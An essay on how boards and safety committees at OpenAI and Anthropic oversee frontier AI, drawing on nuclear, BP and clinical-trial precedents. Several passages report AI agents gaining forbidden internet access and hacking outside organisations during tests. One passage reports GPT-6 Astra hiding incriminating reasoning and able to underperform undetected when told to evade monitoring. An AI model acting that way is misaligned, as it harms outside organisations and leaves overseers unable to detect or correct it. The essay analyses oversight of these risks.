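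Large companies solved a version of this problem for their accounts. Their internal auditors are employees, but the head of internal audit usually reports to the board's audit committee, and to the chief executive only on administrative matters. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function and requires their audit committees to meet the internal auditors separately from management. Directors can use these meetings to ask the auditors about their concerns without the finance chief present.

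*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes internal auditors for AI risk. They would check whether the company's risk management works as described, give the board a more accurate view of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Unlike embedded evaluators, they would be permanent and could look at any team's records. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practices. The last limitation is serious in AI because few people can both interpret a training log and remain independent of those who wrote it.

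An auditor who asked in June 2026 for all cases of agents gaining forbidden internet access would have had a fair chance of finding the internal team's observation from late May. That task is much less demanding than predicting what the agents would do next.

### Employees who go straight to directors

The employee in the hallway in 2022 told OpenAI's directors something that no briefing had. California has since tried to make such disclosures depend less on luck. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to give employees who assess or manage catastrophic risk an anonymous internal way to report dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, the reports may not reach Kolter, who needs them, because he is an observer and not a director at the company that builds the models.

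The three safety researchers who wrote to the SSC in October 2026, after their dismissal, knew a good deal about the July incident. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on structured safety documentation. In their letter, the three warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier was now a reason for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

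They denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article about model designs that are harder to monitor. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies on outside contacts while the company was still developing them. Balesni had removed sensitive details from material he shared with people at other organisations, and had discussed that work with board members and top executives. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive message through access to an executive's email, which she had already asked IT staff to remove, and had reported it within minutes. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never raised the rumour with them.

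OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Mowshowitz summarises the official reason for the firings as some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration, and takes no position on whether it was justified. Outsiders can't settle that from the available accounts. A company that holds valuable and dangerous technology has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets.

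Balesni's contacts with board members suggest that safety staff could talk to directors before October. The remaining staff have now seen three colleagues lose their jobs over information sharing, without a clear public account of which rule they broke. Whoever is right about the dismissals, some staff will probably say less to evaluators, and perhaps to directors. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The SSC could ask for a similar rule allowing any employee to bring it a safety concern without permission, and could insist on reviewing the dismissal of anyone who has done so.

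### Inspectors and a review board in nuclear power

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Roughly every two years, it sends a team of its staff and experienced people from other companies' plants to each site for about two weeks. The team watches operators at work, interviews staff, examines records and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO presents the results to the utility's senior leaders, including the chief executive. It also discusses the grades at a closed annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, so those whose plants did poorly have to face their peers. The plants' mutual insurer uses the grades in setting premiums.

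INPO keeps its reports from the public, which makes operators more willing to be frank with it but prevents outsiders from checking its judgement. It can also take its criticism past a chief executive to the board. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, describes the best-known case. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant to its managers for years without much effect. Early in 1988, INPO's president took the criticism to the owner's board of directors. The company's president soon resigned, and its chief executive retired early. The directors had probably always had the power to make that change, but they had lacked an independent account from people who knew how a good plant runs.

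The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a standing safety committee, the Company Nuclear Review Board, which reviewed the plant from outside its line management. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

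Signs of this had appeared at the plant for years. In September 2002, the NRC's lessons-learned task force described radiation monitor filters that had clogged with rust-coloured particles far more often than they should have, and boric acid that staff had to keep cleaning off the air coolers. Photographs from the 2000 refuelling shutdown showed rusty deposits running from the reactor lid. Different people had seen each sign, and nobody had connected them. The task force concluded that the operator, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to follow up on what they knew or could have known.

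The review board was further from the evidence than any of them, and relied largely on reassuring reports from managers and the plant's quality auditors. After the 2000 shutdown, the auditors commended the engineers for their persistence in cleaning the lid thoroughly, although the engineers had left deposits on it. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, found in its own inquiry that managers had focused on production and done the minimum needed to meet the regulations, so staff had come to accept degraded conditions as normal. People who regard a leak as routine maintenance don't put it on a safety committee's agenda, and the committee can't notice that it's missing if it never looks at the filters.

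Some Davis-Besse employees also knowingly gave the NRC false information in the autumn of 2001 about earlier inspections of the lid, as FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted in 2006 when it agreed to pay $28 million. But the corrosion was already years old in 2001, and the review board had missed it without anyone needing to lie.

INPO's teams also visited the plant during those years and didn't find the hole. An inspection every two years can judge how well people work, but it can easily miss a single defect that the staff have stopped noticing. INPO responded by having every American plant examine how Davis-Besse had come to tolerate the warning signs and whether its own staff were doing the same. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI would be to find out why on-call staff thought on 27 June that the evaluation could continue, and to give the SSC the staff's explanation in their own words.

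## Who decides which questions reach the committee

Even a well-informed committee can spend its meetings on questions that management picked. By the time a launch reaches the SSC, OpenAI's employees have decided what to train, which dangers to test for and how many people should work on safeguards, and the committee votes on the result. If its members had a say in priorities, they could influence those earlier choices too.

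Suppose management values launching a new model now at 10, launching it after two more months of work on safeguards at 6, and not launching it at 0. The committee values the same options at 2, 10 and 0. If management proposes an immediate launch and the committee can only accept or reject it, the committee accepts, because 2 is more than 0. If the committee can put the later launch to a vote itself, it gets 10. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out the general case in 1978 for votes on public budgets. The worse the consequences of rejection for the voters, the further the proposer can move the proposal from what they want.

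The SSC can delay a launch as well as accept or reject it. But if management put too few people on safeguards a year earlier, there won't be enough people to use the extra two months, and the committee can't add them in the week of the launch.

### One option at a time

In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) studied the minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year at each company and record what each person said.

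| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Management gave the board more than one option | 1% of decisions |
| The board did not fully follow the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| The board asked for more information or an update | 8% of items |
| The board took the initiative, by changing a proposal or working out its own | 8.1% of items |
| The board asked, took the initiative or departed from the proposal at least once | 63% of meetings |

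The average meeting covered about six items, so boards that seldom intervened on any one item still took some action in most meetings. They intervened most on audits, purchasing, and staff and benefits. One board spent two meetings on which employees should get a company car, compared its policy with those of other firms and wrote a new one. Strategy made up 1% of the items. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new partner and told the board in an update. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

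Some directors didn't want to choose between alternatives. In one rare case, a board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions that changed the company's results dramatically. For months, the directors refused to choose and told the parties to agree on one set. Directors who asked for alternatives usually also wanted to know which one management preferred.

Directors could also back down over priorities. Two boards thought their chief executive's proposed budget was far too big. One made him write a smaller budget. The other approved the original after its chief executive said that the board's intervention came close to a vote of no confidence.

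Eleven mostly state-owned companies in one small country are a narrow sample. Their directors earned at most a few hundred dollars a meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The minutes don't record private conversations, in which a chief executive may have dropped a plan that directors disliked. But a larger sample probably wouldn't change the basic pattern, in which management brings one proposal and the board discusses it.

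### Who writes the safety framework

At an AI company, much of a safety committee's agenda comes from the safety framework. The people who write the framework choose which abilities staff test for, what result triggers a review and which safeguards are good enough. If they leave a danger out, the committee considers it only if a member raises it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy in a February 2026 rewrite, without explaining why. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The policy still covers AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, so such incidents aren't entirely outside it.

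| Framework | Who proposes changes | Who decides | Part of outside members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Staff, with review by the Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The SSC oversees the decision |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group, senior safety, security, legal and compliance staff, executives | Legal department runs the process | The SSC receives material changes "for oversight" |
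| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors | Outside directors vote; the board consults the LTBT |

OpenAI said in 2024 that the SSC would approve its launch criteria, but the procedure for changing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives the committee less authority. OpenAI's lawyers determine which changes the framework needs. The SSC isn't among those who may propose changes, and the procedure doesn't require its consent. Members can still object, and the committee has a separate contractual right that may cover such changes, but OpenAI hasn't published the terms of that right.

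The new framework explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Not For Private Gain objects that the new framework is weaker. For example, it leaves out the commitment to stop further development once a model reaches "critical" capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research. Yet the new framework is the one OpenAI can be penalized for breaching under California law.

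The older framework had a different problem because it did not yet include safeguards for critical models. OpenAI planned to write them before any model reached that level, but the April 2025 text was still in force when it classed GPT-6 Astra as critical in hacking. The SSC and anyone else reviewing Astra therefore had no standard agreed in advance to judge it against. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update the framework, and it slowed its training in the meantime.

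Anthropic gives its directors a stronger formal position. The board approved the first version of the policy in 2023 and has had to approve changes since then, after consulting the trustees, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*. But executives write the proposals, and Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A part-time director can find each revision reasonable without noticing how much the policy has changed overall.

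### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The February version, 3.0, made the biggest changes. It removed what Anthropic had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's own are worse. Management will probably supply most of the evidence about competitors.

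Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky led the development of the new version. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to TIME, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The policy also required the board to consult the LTBT, but its change log doesn't report what the trustees advised. Outsiders can infer little from the unanimous vote, because boards in the Israeli minutes voted unanimously on about 97% of decisions, even when the discussion had ended without full agreement.

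The company gave two main reasons. The first was that if Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The second reason was that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

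Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company attracts more scrutiny by breaking a public pledge than by publishing a report that calls the risk high and then going ahead. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments and point to Anthropic. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. A footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company wouldn't keep, and they welcome the new risk reports, which also cover some models that only employees use.

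Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took one question away from the outside members and gave them another. Under the old policy, executives who wanted to launch a model without the promised safeguards would have had to invoke the footnote or ask the board to change the rules. Under the new one, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision and tell the board and the trustees afterwards. But if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the trustees must both approve the report, which gives the trustees a veto.

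The trustees can use this power only if someone decides that competitors' risk "plays a major role" in the argument. The policy doesn't name who decides this, and the executives who make the argument are most likely to do so. Anthropic also publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so the trustees may face a question about a model that customers have used for weeks.

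In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. If the trustees asked for that amendment, their request is good evidence that they influence the framework, but the change log doesn't record who proposed it.

### What falls outside the remit

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed its 2025 restructuring and gave the SSC the right to approve company actions relating to "safety and security". As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI hadn't published how it interprets that phrase as of September 2026. The interpretation determines which actions the SSC can approve and when OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission and disregard stockholders' financial interests. Executives may therefore avoid both constraints by describing a decision as commercial.

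Whether a military contract reaches the committee can depend on how staff classify it. Most people would say that letting soldiers use a model to choose targets raises a safety question, but a sales team could reasonably treat the contract as a sale to a large customer. Critics have asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and the answer isn't public. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with a policy about catastrophic risk.

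The SSC's authority over models used inside the company is also uncertain. The Preparedness Framework covers them, but the Frontier Governance Framework covers them only in some cases, where a model might evade oversight. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning wasn't running on the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had set its priorities for where to run the monitors long before anyone could have asked the committee about a release.

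Training is a similar case. The agreements give the SSC oversight of safety practices in both the development and the deployment of models. They explicitly let it require safeguards, up to halting a release, but it is unclear whether this includes stopping a training run. There were rumours in 2026 that OpenAI was training Astra with a technique that made it more capable but harder to monitor. If they are true, a committee that first saw the model at its launch review could accept or refuse it, but could no longer choose a version that was easier to monitor.

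Launch reviews wouldn't show how much computing power safety researchers get. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control highly capable AI. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that it had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised share. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether safety work has enough resources. The company shares its plan for safety research, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, with the board and the trustees, but its policy doesn't require their approval.

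### BP's expert on refineries

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had treated falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe, although a refinery where few people trip or fall can still explode. BP's directors had relied on what corporate management presented to them, and the panel found that this differed greatly from the actual condition of the plants.

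BP's board already had a committee of outside directors for safety, ethics and the environment. On the panel's recommendation, it also appointed an independent expert, Duane Wilson, to report on the refineries for five years. Wilson had served on the panel and had spent his career in the oil industry. He worked for the board and had more access than any part-time director could have, but he covered only the same five refineries.

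On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day and had praised the crew for seven years without a serious personal injury. BP had misjudged the safety of its refineries by relying on the same kind of figure. The Baker panel's warning applied equally to drilling, but no independent expert was reporting to the directors on whether BP's drilling managers had learned from it.

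A second expert might not have prevented the blowout, because people on the rig misread a pressure test that evening and a yearly report to directors in London couldn't have corrected them. Wilson's work didn't solve every problem within his remit either. In October 2009, American safety regulators proposed fines of $87 million, largely because BP hadn't corrected hazards at Texas City as it had agreed to. But BP's board had assigned its best source of information to the site of the last disaster when it was free to ask the same questions about wells.

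BP widened the scope after the spill. Bob Dudley, the new chief executive, created a safety and operational risk division with its own staff inside the operating businesses and authority to intervene in any of the company's technical work. Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had sat on the Baker panel, joined the board in late 2010. In 2012 the board appointed another independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to report on how BP was carrying out the recommendations from its own inquiry into the blowout. Those recommendations covered BP's drilling worldwide.

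OpenAI could repeat BP's mistake by writing rules only for the Hugging Face incident. A committee that now gets excellent reports on hacking evaluations may hear nothing about agents that run the company's own research.

### Rights that give a say in priorities

The easiest right to grant is the right to put items on the agenda. The SSC could have standing items for the plan for the next large training run and for any contract that changes who can use a model. Kolter has the right to observe meetings of OpenAI Group's board, so he can hear about a plan before launch and bring it to his own committee. He needs no one's permission to ask about a plan, but with standing items he wouldn't have to know what to ask about.

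A committee can also commission studies. The LTBT can now have an outsider examine a risk report, which helps when the trustees doubt what the report says but helps less when it omits a danger. To find such dangers, BP's directors would have needed a broader right to choose the subject of a study, and to use that right regularly on parts of the business that had not yet had a disaster.

Approving thresholds in advance lets directors decide before anyone knows which product the decision will delay. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the board also approved the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance, but Anthropic dropped this a year later because its best tests changed too often. Directors could approve the thresholds and leave the tests to staff, though thresholds change too. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in February, April and July 2026. At a minimum, the board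 could require a separate vote, with reasons, whenever staff want to loosen a threshold that a model in training is close to crossing. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler rule, that the board must approve every release above a certain level of capability.

They also suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum staff or investment for its safety goals. A committee could review such a budget without knowing the ideal amount. It would need the planned and actual shares of computing power and staff devoted to safety, perhaps every quarter, and an explanation of any gap. Without those figures, its members would probably learn of a shortfall only when a model was ready to launch before its safeguards were.

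## The power to delay or stop

If a safety committee learns of a shortfall only in the week of a launch, it can affect only the launch. Its influence then depends largely on whether the launch goes ahead if the committee does nothing.

### Advice, objection and consent

A committee with the power to advise gives an opinion, and executives decide. A committee with the power to object can stop a launch, but the launch goes ahead if the committee does nothing. If the company needs the committee's consent, it cannot launch until the committee agrees.

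Suppose a company plans ten launches, two of them with inadequate safeguards. The committee has time to examine five before their launch dates, and it judges those correctly. Assume that executives follow its warnings half the time if it can only advise. The average results are as follows.

| Power | Inadequate launches stopped, out of 2 | Sound launches held up, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.5 | 0 |
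| Objection | 1 | 0 |
| Consent | 2 | 4 |

The members know the same amount in every row. Objection and consent differ only in what happens to the five launches the committee hasn't finished examining.

Requiring the committee's consent for a launch also gives an executive in a hurry a reason to send test results early and make them easy to check, because late results would delay his launch. If launches go ahead by default, he loses nothing by sending them late. Withholding consent also takes less courage than objecting, because a member with doubts only has to say that she isn't ready to vote, rather than interrupt a launch that her colleagues have already scheduled.

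Requiring the committee's consent delayed four sound launches. If that happens often, members will come under pressure to approve what they haven't read, and if they approve everything, the power to withhold consent gives them no added influence.

American drug regulation has used both rules. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, while the company contacted her or her superiors some fifty times. In November 1961 German doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Later in 1962 Congress required FDA approval before any new drug could go on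 sale. Kelsey had shown that a power to object can work, but its success in this case depended on her persistence.

### The wording and use of the SSC's power

OpenAI and Kolter have described the SSC's power in ways that fit all three rules. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns, which is a power to object. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, quotes Kolter as saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". If executives may decline such a request, it is only advice. The committee's approval right under the agreements with the attorneys general seems to be a power to consent.

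Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the powers the committee already had, which suggests that it has a power to object. The contract behind the approval right would probably settle the matter, and the resolution in which the Foundation's board defined the committee's authority might too, but OpenAI hasn't released either document.

O'Brien reported that the committee had four members, including Nakasone, and that all of them except Kolter also sat on the commercial company's board. If the committee overruled that board, most of its members would be overruling a body they belonged to.

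In the same interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath in Musk v. Altman. He testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript of 12 May 2026 quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said its requests for data had also caused informal delays, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

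This is the best public evidence that outside members have changed a release decision at an AI company, and it counts against calling the SSC a figurehead. Kolter had chaired it for twenty months by then, and OpenAI had released more than ten models. But nobody has disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. A delay could have been a week to finish a report or three months to rebuild a safeguard. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they didn't much mind. There is no public case of the committee holding out against an executive determined to launch.

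GPT-6 Astra was probably the hardest release the committee has had to consider. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level in hacking and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that testers had disguised or reworded to get past its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, in which Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

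OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release two days later, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Someone therefore had to judge whether Astra's better behaviour outweighed the greater difficulty of monitoring it, especially since the evidence for better behaviour came from tests.

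Neither document mentions the SSC. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, a much less capable model than Astra. It isn't public whether the committee reviewed the evidence for Astra, voted or set conditions. Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership decides and the committee oversees, so the launch could have gone ahead without a vote. Christiano, the member best able to question the monitoring results, joined six days after the release.

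### Harm before a release

Committee members can use a power over releases only once the company proposes to release something. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* confirms that the Hugging Face breach happened during internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at other companies, all during cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini hacked three companies and Meta's Muse hacked one. Outside members could not have used a veto over releases, even an absolute one, to stop any of these incidents.

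In some respects a model is more dangerous during testing than after release. Testers want to know the worst it can do, so they may weaken its safeguards, as OpenAI did in the July tests. They also give it tools and difficult targets. If the closed environment fails, there may be nothing else to stop the model from causing harm.

OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them, but the approval comes from staff rather than the SSC. A part-time committee couldn't approve every test individually, since Anthropic alone reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs when it looked for break-ins. The committee could approve categories of testing instead. For example, it might let staff run hacking tests with weakened safeguards only in environments that someone outside the testing team had checked for routes to the internet.

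### Who decided on the halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work for safety reasons in 2026. There is little public information about who made these decisions, but what there is suggests the same answer in each case.

| Halt | When | Who announced or explained it | Known part of outside members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its most advanced models | Two weeks, announced 18 August; the largest run waited until 28 August | The company and its safety executives | The SSC received briefings on the controls after the July breach |
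| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | The company | None |
| OpenAI pauses training again | Late September | The company | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Its head of safety systems | None |
| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | 30 November | Its chief executive | None |

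The SSC's involvement is best documented for the August pause. After the breach, OpenAI wrote that it was imposing strict controls that slowed research and regularly briefing the committee on the controls and their effects. That makes the committee an informed observer, and perhaps an adviser. OpenAI's safety executives Amelia Glaese and Saachi Jain explained the pause and the restart to reporters, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. OpenAI also accepted an average increase of 20% in the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

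Less is known about the September pause. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* mentions it only in passing, as a response to recent security concerns. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume when it was confident additional safeguards were in place. That left the company to decide when it had met the condition.

OpenAI held off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. KTVU traces the decision to concerns among OpenAI's own researchers. Jain, an employee, said that OpenAI had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users. The news came one day before the company's annual developers' conference, an awkward time to withhold a product, so executives were evidently willing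 to accept some loss.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a chief executive making the decision. Dario Amodei announced it eleven days after the company's shares began trading, in an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. KTVU's account mentions no role for the board or the LTBT, although a decision of that size would normally go to the board.

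On this record, executives made all five decisions. The record could be misleading, since the two delays Kolter described became public only through a court case. Outside members may have pressed for some of these halts in private, and executives may have expected the SSC to refuse GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI mentioned the committee's oversight in July, when doing so was reassuring. If the committee had initiated a halt in September, the company would have had good reason to mention that too.

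The halts weaken the claim that only outsiders will slow an AI company down. But they came during months of break-ins, investigations and public alarm, when pausing did less damage to executives' reputations than continuing might have. Executives are also as free to end a halt as to start one. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August after meeting requirements it had set itself, and it hasn't said whether the SSC agreed.

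### Pausing a release at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to pause or launch. The decision needs the consent of the board and the trustees only when the argument for it relies heavily on competitors' risk. In other cases, the directors could still instruct the chief executive to wait, because he works for them, but they would have to act on their own initiative.

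Before each release, an internal team examines whether the model could help attackers, according to the summary of Anthropic's share filing in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it. The board's safety and risk committee "helps oversee" this work, in Sharma's words, which doesn't amount to a right to stop a launch.

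Sharma, who works on international AI standards, asks who ensures that Anthropic gets the required approvals before proceeding, and what happens when management, the board and the trust disagree. He recommends that companies specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and what must change before work restarts. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't go ahead and explain later.

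He also wants boards to have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before approving a launch, including continuing computing bills and waiting customers. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a real weakness of any veto. Whatever its formal powers, a committee will hesitate to order a three-month delay that would leave the company short of cash. Amodei's November decision suggests that Anthropic could afford to wait six weeks, but it gives outsiders little evidence of whether anyone could have made him wait if he had wanted to continue.

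### Data monitoring committees

Medicine has decades of experience with part-time outsiders who can stop a project. The sponsor of a large clinical trial, usually a drug company or a public agency, appoints a data monitoring committee of doctors and at least one statistician, who have no other role in the trial. The committee reviews the results during the trial and recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop it.

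The sponsor and the panel agree on a charter before the first review of the results. It covers who sits on the panel, when it meets, which data it receives, who may attend, what limits it will use and who gets its recommendations. Because neither side has seen the results yet, they can't tailor the rules to fit them.

In most such trials, patients, their doctors and the sponsor's staff don't know who is getting the drug. A separate statistician finds out and prepares a report for the panel's closed session. The sponsor's staff don't attend that session, but they may join an open one to discuss recruitment and the quality of the data. The FDA recommended this separation in its 2006 guidance on the panels, partly because a sponsor that knew the interim results might change the trial, even unintentionally. If all is well, the panel tells the sponsor to continue and gives no figures. The panel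 therefore knows more than the company about the facts that matter most, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms, E is high and e is close to zero.

The limits reduce the false alarms that come from checking results repeatedly. Trial statisticians divide the difference between the two groups by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, and call the result z. If a drug has no effect, a single check will find z above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time. But if a panel checks the results five times as they accumulate and stops whenever z passes either value, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

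O'Brien and Fleming's *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979) solves this by demanding much stronger evidence early on. With K planned looks at the data, the limit at look number k is

z_k = C × √(K/k)

where C keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. For five looks, C is about 2.04, so the limits are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

Suppose a trial will enrol 2,000 patients, half on the drug and half on a placebo, and the panel looks after every 400.

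| Look | Patients in each group | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on drug | z | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 16 | 2.19 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 400 | 60 | 36 | 2.61 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 600 | 90 | 54 | 3.20 | 2.63 |

At the first look, the drug has nearly halved the number of deaths, and z is already above 1.96. But only 46 people have died, and a few more or fewer deaths would change the result, so the panel lets the trial continue. At the third look, 15% of the placebo group and 9% of the drug group have died. The difference is 6 percentage points and its standard error is 1.88, so z is 3.20, over the limit. The panel recommends stopping, and the doctors can offer everyone the drug.

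The limit is a guide, and the panel may continue the trial past it because of side effects or doubts about the data. Panels also tend to accept weaker evidence for stopping when a drug seems harmful, because patients shouldn't have to keep dying while they wait for conclusive proof.

### Three panels and their sponsors

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasonably believing that these beats led to sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by the US government, tested whether the drugs saved lives. In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of them, encainide and flecainide, on the recommendation of the trial's monitoring board. In the final count, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The board saw the difference because it had every patient's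 results sorted by treatment, but a doctor who had treated a handful of these patients couldn't have seen it, because some heart attack survivors die anyway.

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in its American trial. The trial's monitoring board, which a US government institute had convened, wrote to the company and the government that this figure used outdated data and that later analyses had shown 69% to 74%. The institute made the concern public within a day. On 25 March AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis that put the figure at 76%, only a little below the first, so the company's error mattered less than the uproar suggested. The board had no power to correct the announcement, but it could take its concern to a government body that was willing to make it public.

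The panel in Merck's VIGOR trial did much less. The trial compared Vioxx, a painkiller, with naproxen, an older one, mainly to see which caused fewer stomach problems. NPR reported in 2006, from company documents, that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or suffered serious heart problems by November 1999, compared with 41 on naproxen, in groups of about 4,000 each. The panel let the trial continue. Naproxen might have protected the heart and Vioxx might have done no harm, and without a placebo group nobody could be sure. The following month, the panel asked Merck for a plan to analyse the heart results.

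Critics argued that the panel should have acted on such a large difference, and pointed out that its chairman had a financial interest in Merck. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after the monitoring board of another trial, which compared the drug with a placebo, recommended stopping that trial. The VIGOR panel had access to the figures but had no limit for heart problems agreed in advance, so its members had to decide during the trial how much harm was too much, when there was a possible harmless explanation for the difference.

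### Why sponsors usually comply

Under the classification above, these panels have only the weakest power, advice. Sponsors still rarely reject a recommendation to stop, partly because only the panel knows the results. A sponsor that demanded the data before deciding would damage the trial it wanted to continue.

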